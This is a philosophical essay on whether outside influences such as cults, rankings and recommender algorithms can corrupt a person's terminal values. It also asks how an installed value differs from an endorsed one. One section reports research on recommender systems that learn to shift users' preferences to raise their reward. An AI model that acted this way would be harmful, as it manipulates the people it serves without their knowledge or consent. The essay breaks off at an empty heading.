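# Whether Terminal Values Can Be Corrupted from Outside, and How to Tell an Installed Value from an Endorsed One

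## What terminal values are, and what it means to install or endorse one

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, not only as a means to something else. Many people value friendship, knowledge and their children's welfare in this way. No one chooses all of their terminal values. Parents, schools, religions, friends, advertisers and drugs affect what people come to care about, and recommendation algorithms and chatbots now do too. Philosophers and psychologists ask whether such influences can corrupt a terminal value, that is, change it for the worse by some stated standard, such as the person's earlier values or what is in fact good. They also ask how anyone, including the person who holds the value, could tell a value installed by an outside process from one the person endorses.

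### Ends, means and valuing

An instrumental value is something a person values because they believe it leads to something else they value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gives an example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. A man whose sister has pneumonia wants to give her penicillin, and he wants her to live. English uses "want" for both, but if he learned that penicillin would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her, and he would still want her to live.

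Yudkowsky restates the example in terms of decision theory. A utility function U gives each outcome a number: 1 if the sister lives, 0 if she dies. A probability function P gives the chance of each outcome under each action: she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over all outcomes O, of the outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

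EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Taking penicillin scores 0.9 and not taking it scores 0.3, so the man takes it. His terminal value is part of his utility function, U. Penicillin's instrumental value comes from his probabilities, P, so it rises and falls with his beliefs about what penicillin does. An influence can change a terminal value only by changing U.

A terminal value can be outweighed by other values. If saving the sister would destroy the Earth, her brother would withhold the drug, grieve, and still value her life for its own sake. People also have no utility function that they can read. Yudkowsky concedes that human minds jumble means and ends together, and that sorting them takes error-prone "cognitive archaeology". Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that reducing crime is itself a means of protecting what they care about, people's lives.

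In *Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (2025) says that a person at least "thinly" values something at a given time if they are then positively motivated toward it and believe it to be good. A smoker who craves cigarettes but thinks them bad lacks the belief, and someone who thinks opera is good but feels no pull toward it lacks the motivation. Mele offers this definition only to clarify his own meaning, not as a theory of valuing. We can use it here if we add that, for a terminal value, the person must want the thing and think it good apart from what it leads to. Whether someone meets the definition depends on their state of mind at one moment, not on how they came to be in that state.

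### Origin and attitude

An installed value is one that came from a process the person did not direct and had no real chance to assess. An endorsed value is one the person stands behind on reflection. "Installed" describes only the value's origin, while "endorsed" describes the person's present attitude toward it, so a value can be both, neither, or only one of the two.

| | The person endorses the value | The person rejects the value |
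|---|---|---|
| **Installed** | A woman whose parents raised her to prize honesty thinks it over as an adult and stands by it. | A lawyer chose her career to please her parents. She now wishes that pleasing them had less hold on her. |
| **Self-directed** | A man sets out to learn to love jazz, succeeds, and is glad that he did. | A walker buys a step counter to make herself care about her daily count. Later she decides that this was a mistake. |

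*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) observes that people often get the beginnings of their values from parents, teachers, friends and colleagues. Small children have little chance to assess these values, so nearly everyone starts out with installed values. Many people later endorse theirs, so calling a value "installed" is not by itself a criticism.

The lawyer is an example from Etienne Brown's *Recommended Selves* (2025), an article on authenticity and recommendation algorithms. She would rather be a painter but still goes to the office every day. Brown does not say where her wish to please her parents came from, though upbringing is the obvious guess. If she has kept the motivation but lost the belief, she may no longer value pleasing them on Mele's definition. "Rejected" has to cover people in her position and people who have also lost the motivation. Nguyen got further than the lawyer. According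 to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, he grew so bored with the work he produced for his profession's metrics that he nearly left philosophy after ten years, but then he abandoned the metrics and followed his curiosity.

The step counter is also Nguyen's example. A relative of his went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners to meet their daily goals. People know the count will motivate them and often buy the device for that reason, so the purchase can be entirely deliberate. But Nguyen guesses that the friends never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. They chose the device, and that ranking developed afterwards. Self-direction evidently comes in degrees, and a single value can be partly chosen and partly acquired without a decision.

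The phrase "installed rather than endorsed" therefore conflates a question about the past, how someone came to have a value, with a question about the present, whether she stands by it. It wrongly implies that evidence of a value being installed counts against its being endorsed. Proof that the honest woman's parents drilled honesty into her would leave open whether she stands by it now. And the walker's regret is no sign that anyone else planted her interest in steps.

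The answers can still be connected, because the process that installed a value may also have shaped the judgment with which the person now approves of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) raises this difficulty for theories that rest on endorsement. Philosophers disagree about whether a value's origin matters at all once someone endorses it wholeheartedly.

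### Three ways to come to love jazz

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a series of essays on AI and changing human values, describes three characters who all come to love jazz, each by a different route.

Daniel starts out bored by jazz. He goes to a concert with a friend who loves it and secretly sleeps through parts of the performance. Yet he suspects that the music contains something he has not grasped, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to pay attention, but the music gradually begins to sound different to him, and he comes to appreciate it as deeply as his friend does. Nobody forced him, and he could have stopped at any point.

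Elsa has no feeling for jazz either. She joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz and uses elaborate coercive persuasion and psychoactive substances on its members until they love it. She may have chosen her first meetings with the group freely, but its methods then exploited her psychology and left her little power to slow or redirect the change.

Finley has no opinion about jazz. A recommender system, an algorithm that picks what a platform shows each user next, starts showing Finley videos about the joys of jazz. Within a few weeks Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about it. Finley had no inkling of this interest beforehand and didn't go looking for it, but wasn't coerced into it either.

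Loving jazz is harmless, so anything wrong in Elsa's case must lie in how she came to love it. For Ammann, what matters is how much each person directed their own change, and by that measure she finds Finley's case ambiguous. The company designed the recommender more to earn revenue than to broaden Finley's experience, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. Still, Finley kept far more control than Elsa did.

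In the table's terms, Daniel's love of jazz is self-directed, Elsa's is installed, and Finley's is somewhere between. The stories do not show which of them endorse their love of jazz. Elsa might defend jazz more fervently today than Daniel would. Outside influence alone does not distinguish the three either, since Daniel was influenced by his friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) makes the general point that no one governs herself free of influences she did not authorise, and that the hard part is to say which of them undermine self-government. The three examples recur below as test cases.

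### Ordinary and wholesale manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes two very different things that philosophers call "manipulation". The first is ordinary, everyday manipulation. For example, Irving wants Tonya to do something other than what she plans to do, and he has failed to persuade her with reasons. So he charms her, makes her feel guilty, warns that her friends will scorn her, or leads her to doubt her own judgment. The second is global manipulation, in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, typically by supernatural intervention, direct engineering of the brain or an extreme programme of indoctrination.

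Mele's best-known thought experiments involve the wholesale replacement of a person's values. In one, a woman has worked hard to become exceptionally kind. Overnight, without her consent, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. Many readers feel she is not morally responsible for what she does, and Mele uses that reaction to argue that a person's history matters to responsibility.

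It is risky to apply verdicts about the kind woman to Tonya. The kind woman lost the values from which she could have objected, and she lost them on an exact date. Tonya keeps nearly everything she cared about before and can use it to reflect on what Irving did. Irving also wants only one decision from her. A guilt trip may change what Tonya does on Saturday without changing her terminal values, and it would presumably take a long run of such episodes to give her a new one. According to the encyclopedia entry, few philosophers have studied how ordinary and wholesale manipulation relate.

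People sometimes describe everyday influence in wholesale terms. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man assailed by demons that gave him a passion for silk shirts one day and for kitchenware another. The same entry contrasts him with Michael Phillips, who gathered empirical evidence that critics vastly overestimate what advertising can do. Elsa's cult falls between the two kinds, because it uses the methods of the thought experiments but only one altered value appears in her story.

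### Influence without an intention

Irving and the leaders of Elsa's cult want something from their targets, but a recommender system, a market or a custom can also change what people value without wanting anything.

One route is what Nguyen calls value capture. Someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enters a setting that supplies a simplified version of them, usually a number, which then "takes over", as Daily Nous quotes him in *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). His main case draws on the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied online discussions among prospective law students. Before the magazine *US News and World Report* ranked American law schools, applicants often read about a school's mission, visited it, and asked themselves what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most chose mainly by rank. Some were only responding to incentives,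 because employers look at rankings too, but a majority seemed to care about rank for its own sake. Online discussions are only indirect evidence of what people value in this way. The explanation does not require that the magazine's staff wanted to change students' values.

Nguyen's second case is stronger on this point because the change went against what the committee behind the measure had urged. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life. The committee published it with a long report and loud warnings that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became intensely concerned with their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it.

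Recommender systems work through feedback from behaviour. Brown describes how a platform first removes content that breaks its rules, then narrows the remainder to about 500 items for each user, scores them, and finally reorders them for variety. A simplified scoring formula, which Brown takes from the researchers Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, looks like this:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

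Pr is the predicted probability. Every positive term is a forecast of a user action, but no term measures whether the user's tastes have changed or whether they would welcome the change.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a system can learn to change people even if no designer intended it. In the paper's terms, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. Suppose a recommender is rewarded for watch time, and Finley, who has no strong tastes, watches for ten minutes a night but would watch for an hour after coming to love jazz. If training optimises total reward over many sessions, outputs that lead Finley to love jazz bring more reward, and training can strengthen the tendency to produce them. This may not happen if the training data are too thin, or if the system has too little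 power over people to increase its reward by changing them. The time horizon also matters, because no recommender can addict a user in a single step. Carroll and colleagues use the word "intent" only for systems whose behaviour can be understood as planning toward an objective, and they make no claim about minds in using it.

*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), by the philosophers Rachel Sterken, Jessica Pepp and Eliot Michaelson, addresses a question related to whether a value that arose in this way has an author. They imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them, as measured by viewing time. The engineer does not foresee that the algorithm will end up serving extreme right-wing propaganda and gun advertisements, because both sympathisers and horrified opponents keep watching. They compare this with a man three months sober who sees a stranger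 in a restaurant. The stranger looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk. Both influences bypass the person's reasoning, yet only the first looks like manipulation. They explain that the algorithm shows propaganda partly because of its effect on people, whereas the stranger's resemblance to the former partner is not explained by its effect on the man.

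Leaving aside the condition about bypassing reason, which is a separate matter, their test doesn't require an author to have a mind. An influence is the author of a value if its tendency to produce such values in people helps explain why the influence exists or takes the form it does. Someone who sets out to change another person's values easily meets the test. A market can meet it too, if firms keep the advertisements that make people want things and drop the others. So can a custom that survives because children who grow up with it come to cherish it. The stranger in the restaurant is a cause but not an author. Finley's recommender is an author if it kept serving jazz because jazz videos tend to hook people like Finley. If jazz turned up once by accident and Finley took it from there, the recommender was more like the stranger. Daniel is largely the author of his own love of jazz.

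In the academic chapter behind the essay, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues tentatively favour changing the concept of manipulation to make better sense of machines, rather than claiming that the concept already covers them. Michael Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* instead argues that manipulators try to influence people effectively and are indifferent to whether the influence reveals any reasons to those people. He illustrates this with YouTube's "watch next" algorithm. Calling an algorithm an author does not excuse the people who built it. Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for the safety of their systems, however unpredictable those systems become, and Sterken and her co-authors want companies to take precautions before release.

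### The order of the inquiry

The first question is whether outside influence can corrupt a terminal value at all, since otherwise there is nothing to detect. In a particular case, the next questions are whether a terminal value changed or only a belief, what caused the change, whether the value lasts after that cause is gone, and whether the process worked through the person's reasoning. Then we can ask whether the person endorses the value now, whether they still endorse it after learning where it came from, and whether they would endorse it after ideal reflection. If the answers conflict, someone has to decide whose judgment counts. Designers of AI systems that learn people's values while affecting them face the same questions in practice.

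## Whether a terminal value can be corrupted at all

Three arguments are used to deny that there is any corruption of terminal values to detect. Each starts from something true, but none succeeds as it stands. The first is that a value which changes was never terminal. The second is that nobody can justifiably call the change a corruption. The third is that every value comes from outside causes, so none is more "installed" than another. The second comes closest to succeeding, because anyone who calls a value corrupted has to say by what standard.

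### Whether a value that changes was ever terminal

1. A terminal value does not change.
2. This value changed.
3. So it was not terminal, and whatever changed it affected at most an instrumental value.

People defend this argument mostly in online forums about AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend. One commenter holds that our real terminal values are, by their nature, the ones we do not want to lose, so what others call "value change" is only change in instrumental values. On this account, if a woman comes to want a different kind of society, her old opinion about society was only instrumental, and her terminal value was some view about how such opinions should develop.

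The first premise might be a definition or a finding about people. If it is a definition, it doesn't settle whether a terminal value can be corrupted. Suppose a man cares about his brother for the brother's own sake for twenty years, and then stops. The definition implies that he never cared about him in that way, so we couldn't know what anyone valued for its own sake until they died. We would also need a new word for what the man had for those twenty years, and could then ask whether an outside influence can corrupt that. Mele's definition of valuing avoids these problems because it concerns a person's state of mind at one moment and implies nothing about how long a value lasts.

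To treat the premise as a finding, we need a way to identify terminal values without first checking whether they lasted. Yudkowsky's penicillin example provides a test, which is whether the person would still want the thing if they learned that it led to nothing further. Values that pass this test do change. In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, the philosopher Michael McKenna cites Nomy Arpaly on religious conversions, the birth of a child and falling hormone levels, all of which can transform what a person cares about. A new father's concern for his daughter, for example, is hardly a means to something he already wanted.

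The forum defenders accept most of this. The commenter who calls value change instrumental admits that people are too incoherent to have unchangeable terminal values. Another, who thinks terminal values ought to stay fixed, accepts that a blow to the head can change them. A third agrees that people absorb terminal values from those around them, and only hopes nobody builds a powerful AI that does the same.

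That leaves a claim about rationality, and decision theory gives it some support. Imagine a woman who values only time with her friends, and a hypnotist who offers to make her value only her step count. On a free evening she can have dinner with friends, with four hours of company and 1,000 steps, or walk alone, with no company and 20,000 steps. If she keeps her present values, she will go to dinner, which scores 4 by those values. If she accepts the hypnosis, she will walk, which scores 0 by her present values. So she refuses, unless the hypnotist can offer her enough extra company to make up the loss. But she has this reason to protect her terminal value only because the hypnosis could change it.

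People also don't always protect what they value for its own sake. Semaglutide, the drug sold as Ozempic, reduces hunger and with it some of the pleasure of a long meal. People who love food take it anyway because they care more about their health or looks.

A defender can still look for a more abstract value that survived. Perhaps a man who gave up jazz for chess always wanted to be absorbed in something difficult, and jazz was only a means. Such explanations are sometimes right, and it is worth checking for one before calling the change corruption. But for this one to hold, the man must really have wanted absorption and thought it good. If the defender claims only that "he always valued whatever he valued", we learn nothing about the man, because that would be true however his values changed.

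### Whether anyone is in a position to call it a corruption

Suppose the hypnotist goes ahead without the woman's consent, and later offers to change her back. She now runs the same calculation in steps. Keeping her new value means 20,000 steps on a free evening and giving it up means 1,000, so she refuses again. Before the hypnosis she would have called the change a disaster, and now she would call its reversal one. Generalised, the example becomes an argument:

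1. To call a change of values a corruption is to say that it made them worse by some standard.
2. The only standards available are the person's old values and their new ones.
3. The old values condemn the change, the new ones approve it, and neither set has authority over the other.
4. So nobody can call the change a corruption without simply taking a side.

The third premise fits the woman because she had only one value and lost it entirely. It fits other people less well. The walker with the step counter came to regret her new interest, and the man who set out to love jazz approved of his before he had it. Most changes also leave most of a person's values alone. The philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, points out that a desire can seem alien to someone only against a background of traits that they do identify with. A man who picks up a love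 of gambling from his colleagues still loves his children, and he can judge the gambling by what it does to them, a standard he already held before the change.

An outside influence could remove the background as well. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give more of Mele's story of Sweet Sally, the kind woman. The psychologists copy a killer's values into her from a man named Chuck and erase any values that compete with them. They leave her memory intact, so she is surprised when she wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. She checks the desire against the rest of her values and judges, correctly, that it fits them. She sees no good reason not to kill him as long as she can get away with it, and she does so that afternoon. Sally had nothing left by which she could have recognized that something was wrong. To call her corrupted,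 we have to judge her by either her old values or a standard from outside her. Whether such outside standards exist is a question for metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what makes them true.

A moral realist thinks that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, killing George was bad, so Sally's new values, which favour killing him, are worse than her old ones, and her approval of them doesn't change that. This is the most direct answer to the argument, and it rejects the second premise. But the realist has to explain how we know what is good, and must also accept that manipulation can improve people. De Marco and Cyr discuss a reversed case in which the manipulators make Chuck as kind as Sally used to be, and he goes on to do charitable deeds that were once unthinkable to him. On a realist view, the manipulators did not corrupt his values,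 however badly they treated him.

Constructivists hold that truths about value depend on the standpoint of those who value things, but they disagree about how much all such standpoints have in common. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that valuing anything at all commits a person to certain moral judgments. If she is right, Sally's new values conflict with a commitment she still has, even if she never notices. Sharon Street, who follows Hume, disagrees. A common example in this debate is an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer and whose other values fit that aim perfectly. On Street's view, he makes no mistake by his own standards, and Sally after the operation is much like him. A Humean constructivist can criticise her from George's standpoint or that of her former self, but not from her present one. The gambler is an easier case, because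 his new passion conflicts with other things he values.

A subjectivist ties value to people's attitudes. David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value roughly as what we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value. He notes that this leaves open which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. The subjectivist's judgment of Sally's new values depends on both. If "we" means people in general, they would presumably not value the killing of George, and the subjectivist can condemn her new values almost as firmly as the realist does. If the standard is what Sally herself would value, we have to choose between Sally the evening before the operation and Sally the morning after. Ideal conditions may not help the later Sally, because the psychologists altered the dispositions those conditions are supposed to bring out.

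The views differ most if everyone on Earth wakes up with Chuck's values. A realist would say that murder is still bad and everyone is now wrong about it. A subjectivist who uses "we" to mean whoever is alive has to say that murder has become good. The subjectivist could avoid this by defining "we" as people as they were the night before, but people with the new values could just as easily define "we" as themselves.

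So the argument works only against some theories of value, and only when the replacement is so complete and coherent that nothing the person still values counts against it. Even then, we can try to detect whether the change was a corruption by a named standard. The later Sally can agree that her change was terrible by the standard of her old values, even though she no longer cares about that standard. Both Sallys could agree about this without settling which of them we should listen to.

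### Whether outside causes install every value alike

1. A value is installed if it comes from causes outside the person's control.
2. Every value ultimately comes from such causes.
3. So every value is installed, and in this respect Elsa's love of jazz, which came from a cult, is no different from Daniel's, which came from weeks of patient listening.

Strawson's regress is the best-known support for the second premise. If Daniel is truly responsible for loving jazz, he must have consciously chosen to become someone who loves it. To make that choice, he needed preferences, values or ideals to choose by, which Strawson calls principles of choice (P1). These might be his curiosity and his respect for his friend's taste. But to be truly responsible for the result, he must also be responsible for P1, so he must have chosen P1 by earlier principles (P2), and so on. He would have to complete an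 infinite series of choices, which is impossible. If his curiosity came from random events instead, he wouldn't be truly responsible for it either.

Strawson uses the regress to argue against a demanding kind of moral responsibility, one that would at least make sense of punishing people with eternal torment in hell. Philosophers have disputed the argument even for this kind of responsibility. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, replies that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the idea that responsible people must have created themselves. McKenna objects that this requirement only expresses the conviction that determined people are not responsible, so it cannot support that conviction.

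We don't need to settle that dispute to answer the question about values, because Strawson accepts that people can change the way they are in certain respects. He denies only that this could make them ultimately responsible for how they are. Daniel did not choose the curiosity he started with, but he directed his own change far more than Elsa did hers. The argument obscures this difference by calling any value with an outside cause "installed", even one that the person worked to acquire.

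### Pereboom's four cases

The philosopher Derk Pereboom presents a harder challenge, because he argues that how someone came to reason as they do makes no difference to their responsibility. He is arguing against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and morally responsible even if determinism is true and the past and the laws of nature fix everything they do. Gregg Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* sets out the argument.

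In all four cases, Professor Plum decides to kill a woman called White for personal advantage, and he meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed. The decision is in character, since selfish reasons often weigh heavily with him. His desire to kill her is not irresistible, and it is the desire he wants to act on. He responds to reasons, in that he would not have done it if he had expected much worse consequences for himself. He can also regulate his conduct by moral reasons, and usually does when the selfish ones are weak.

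In Case 1, neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain with a radio-like device. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning selfish enough to guarantee that he will decide to kill her. Otherwise, he would have let her live. Pereboom finds it intuitive that this Plum is not responsible. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he specifies that the scientists induce exactly 15 units of "egoistic strength", the minimum needed to make Plum kill White. If Plum had just heard that a good journal had accepted his paper, the scientists would have needed 16. Pereboom adds this detail to show that no irresistible force is at work.

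In Case 2 the scientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, so that he will one day decide to kill White. Pereboom thinks it would be unprincipled to hold this Plum responsible merely because the programming came forty years before the decision instead of a few seconds.

Case 3 replaces the scientists with Plum's community, which trains him to reason in the same selfish way and completes the training before he can prevent or change it. Anyone who thinks Plum is responsible here but not in Case 2 must identify a feature that explains the difference, and Pereboom believes there isn't one.

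In Case 4, Plum has a normal upbringing in a universe where determinism is true. Unlike in Case 3, no other people bring about his decision. To show that this difference doesn't matter, Pereboom replaces the scientists in the first two cases with a machine that came into being spontaneously. Plum still seems not to be responsible. Pereboom concludes that the best explanation for this in all four cases is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision, and if so, nobody in a deterministic universe deserves blame for anything.

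Case 1 matters least for terminal values because the scientists only strengthen Plum's existing selfishness for a single decision. In Cases 2 and 3, the selfish outlook itself comes from outside. If scientists installed it in Case 2 and nothing relevant changes by Case 4, then ordinary upbringing seems to install values just as much as programming does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, incompatibilists about autonomy think mind control only draws our attention to what is true of every motive whose determining causes are outside our control.

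### Denying that the cases are alike

Compatibilists can reply that Pereboom has overlooked a difference between his cases. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, finds one between Case 1 and Case 2. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, but the packing "masks" its fragility, so it does not break when dropped. People's abilities can be masked too. A paramedic handcuffed to a streetlight keeps the ability to save a dying patient but cannot use it, and we don't blame him unless he handcuffed himself so that the patient would die. In Case 1 the scientists interfere with Plum's deliberation. He still makes a choice, but his own ability to choose for reasons plays a smaller part in it than usual.

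Turyn argues that determinism masks nothing. If it did, we would have to say that the laws of nature had masked a fragile glass's fragility whenever it survived a fall. In Case 2, the programming ends long before Plum deliberates and his abilities operate normally, so Turyn accepts that this Plum is responsible. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) also challenges Case 1, arguing that such direct control leaves Plum without any intentional agency.

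Even if these replies save compatibilism, they are less helpful for recognising an installed value. They separate Case 1 from the other cases, but the selfish outlook that came from outside first appears in Case 2. The drugs may have masked Elsa's judgment while the cult was giving them to her, but she still loves jazz after they have worn off, when there may be nothing left to mask her judgment.

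De Marco and Cyr describe a general worry about replies of this kind. Whatever condition the compatibilist adds, a critic can invent a manipulated person who meets it. If the problem with manipulation is that it bypasses a person's capacities, the critic can cite Mele's goddess Diana, who creates a zygote so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie grows up like anyone else, and nothing bypasses his capacities. If the problem is the manipulator, Natalie's case has none. She was as sweet as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm over her house changed her values in the same way as Sally's. Anyone who finds Natalie as blameless as Sally cannot explain that judgment by a manipulator's intentions. Mele's own conditions for when a change of values undermines responsibility concern the process that produced the change, and belong with the question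 of whether that process worked through the person's reasoning.

### Accepting that the manipulated person may be free

McKenna accepts that the cases are alike but works through them in reverse, starting with Case 4. Plum in that case can feel remorse, pride, gratitude and resentment, and he grew up as most people do. A reader who is undecided about determinism cannot begin by assuming that Plum is not responsible, since that is the point in dispute. If the cases do not differ in any relevant way, the same uncertainty applies to Case 3, then Case 2, then Case 1. McKenna concludes only that Plum in Case 1 is not clearly unfree.

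Pereboom answers that an undecided reader should stay open to clearer cases, and that Case 1 is one. McKenna grants that it should move such a reader somewhat towards Pereboom's side, but thinks that real lives should count as well. He describes Ann, who as a child watched a parent die slowly under chemotherapy and came to value life as something not to be squandered. Ann regards this history as a source of her autonomy rather than an obstacle to her freedom, and most people would agree. According to McKenna, Pereboom acknowledges that this reaction counts against his position. Pereboom also says his argument is "not rationally coercive", meaning that a compatibilist with different intuitions about the cases is not being irrational.

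Harry Frankfurt went further than McKenna. As De Marco and Cyr report, he held that how freely a person acts does not depend on the origin of the conditions that led to the choice. On his view, Sally kills George as freely as Chuck kills his own victim. That is hard to accept, but it still leaves a difference between them. Chuck once had mixed feelings about his cruelty and deliberately set out to become wholehearted about it, while Sally did nothing to acquire hers. McKenna has suggested that people like Sally are fully responsible for what they do after the manipulation but, unlike the rest of us, cannot be responsible for the characters they act from.

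The difference between Daniel and Elsa remains even if Pereboom is right. He claims that Plum deserves no blame in any of the four cases, despite their different histories, because factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision in each. This claim is only about blame, and Pereboom keeps some distinctions between people for practical purposes. He thinks we may still ask a wrongdoer "Do you think it was the right thing to do?" in order to protect others, repair relationships and improve the wrongdoer's character, and asking this makes sense only with people who respond to reasons. Someone who believes that nobody deserves blame can therefore still ask whether Elsa had any chance to assess what the cult was doing to her. Ann had no such chance either. Her value is installed, she endorses it, and it is hard to see by what standard anyone would call it corrupt.

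### What "corrupted" can mean

To call a value corrupted, then, a person has to choose a standard, and every choice brings commitments with it.

| Standard | Sally's new values | Elsa's love of jazz | What the standard commits one to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's earlier values | Corrupt | Corrupt only if it displaces things she used to care about more | A racist who comes to respect his neighbours has corrupt values too, if his earlier values condemn the change. |
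| The values that survived the change | No verdict, because the psychologists erased those that would have objected | Corrupt if it clashes with the rest of what she values | The influence must have left the rest of the person's values sound. |
| The person's informed judgment | Depends on whether the earlier or the later Sally judges | Corrupt if she would give it up with full information and clear reasoning | Someone must say which conditions are ideal, and whether the influence also altered the judgment. |
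| What is in fact good | Corrupt | Not corrupt | Some values are better than others whatever the person thinks of them, and manipulation can improve people. |

A realist can use the last standard without difficulty, and so can a Kantian constructivist on moral questions. Humean constructivists and subjectivists will mostly rely on the other three. A realist can also use those three if they are unsure what is good, or if they think many different lives are equally good and want to know only whether this life is still going the way the person wanted.

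The cult can wrong Elsa, by taking away her control over what she came to care about, without making her values any worse. Its appalling treatment of her is therefore consistent with her row of verdicts, which may seem too lenient. Her love of jazz might be perfectly sound by three of the standards, and it certainly is by the last.

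## Checking that a terminal value changed, and not a belief

A woman who has given to a charity every month for years cancels her donation. She may have stopped caring about the charity's cause, or she may care as much as ever but have read that the charity is badly run. Either could lead her to cancel, so we can't tell from the cancellation alone whether a value changed or only a belief.

### The chance of success and the value of success

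What a donation is worth to the woman is the chance that it works multiplied by the value she places on success. Suppose the chance was 0.5 and the value 10, so that donating was worth 5 to her. It is now worth only 1, and she would rather keep the money. That fall could have come about in either of two ways:

| | Chance that it works | Value of success | Worth of donating | Worth of a guaranteed success |
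|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| She has lost confidence in the charity | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| She cares less about its cause | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The last column shows how to tell whether she has lost confidence or cares less. If someone she trusts offers her a donation that is certain to work, the chance of success is 1, so the donation is worth as much to her as success itself. That is 10 if she has only lost confidence, and 2 if she cares less. If both the chance and the value fell, say to 0.25 and 4, an ordinary donation is also worth 1, but the certain one is worth 4.

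We have to measure these worths in some unit. Suppose the woman would once have volunteered ten evenings to guarantee the cause's success, and now she would volunteer two. Perhaps she cares less about the cause, or perhaps she has a new baby and each evening is worth more to her. We can check by asking how many evenings she would give up for other things she cares about. If those numbers have also dropped by four fifths, the change is probably in the value of her evenings.

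Even if the woman really does value success less, the cause may be a changed belief. Suppose the charity hands out mosquito nets, and "success" means that the nets reach families. If she reads that families use the nets for fishing, she will value guaranteed delivery much less, though she cares about children's lives as much as before. We then have to repeat the offer, this time guaranteeing that the children survive. A terminal value has changed only if the fall remains when we guarantee something she would want even if it led to nothing else.

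### Rankings, ratings and choices

Psychologists rarely make offers like these. They usually ask people how important various values are to them, and count a different answer later as a change. The social psychologist Milton Rokeach had people rank 18 "terminal" values, which he defined as desirable end states of existence, and 18 "instrumental" values, which he defined as desirable modes of behaviour. The first list included freedom, equality and family security, and the second included being honest and being polite. But the two lists don't separate what people value for its own sake from what they value as a means. A man may want national security, which is on the terminal list, only because he thinks it protects his family. If he decides that a large army makes war more likely, he may rank national security lower without any change in what he values for its own sake. Many people also value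 honesty for its own sake, although it is on the instrumental list.

In a ranking, one value can rise only if another falls. If a man who ranked family security first and equality second comes to care less about his family's security, equality may move up to first place although he cares no more about it than before. Many people also find the task hard, and McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, quotes Rokeach's remark that respondents often feel sure they ranked the values more or less at random. When about 116 Michigan State students ranked the terminal values three times in 1970, the correlation between a value's first rank and its later rank averaged 0.64 after about three weeks and 0.57 after six. If the students' values had been drifting steadily, the correlation should have dropped more between the third and sixth weeks, so most of the movement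 was probably measurement error. A shift of two or three places therefore tells us little about any one person, but an average shift of that size across a large group can be meaningful when compared with a control group.

Most recent research uses Shalom Schwartz's theory, which *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) summarises. Schwartz identifies ten basic values and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), share goals, while values far apart, such as benevolence and power, conflict. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people and say how similar each person is to them.

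Ratings avoid the problem with rankings because two of them can rise together, but people may start using the scale differently. Suppose a man rates three values 6, 4 and 2, and a month later rates them 7, 5 and 3. He may just be rating more generously. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating on each occasion, which gives 2, 0 and −2 both times. But if he really has come to care more about all three values, the correction removes that change too.

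People also give answers they think will please. Someone who has just spent half an hour reading about the benefits of kindness knows which rating the researchers hope for. A control group that reads about something else doesn't solve this problem, because only the first group has received the hint. It helps to wait a few weeks before asking again, and to observe behaviour that people don't connect with the experiment.

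Choices are harder to fake when something is at stake, but, as with the charity, they depend on beliefs as well as values. They also depend on what a person has in mind at the time. Russo and colleagues therefore distinguish between making a value more important to people and making it more "accessible", so that it comes to mind more easily. In one experiment they describe, participants unscrambled 20 sentences made of words about the environment. A task like that can prompt people to act on their concern for nature without increasing it. The woman may have stopped giving only because the charity stopped writing to her, in which case a reminder would be enough for her to start again.

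### Rokeach's self-confrontation experiments

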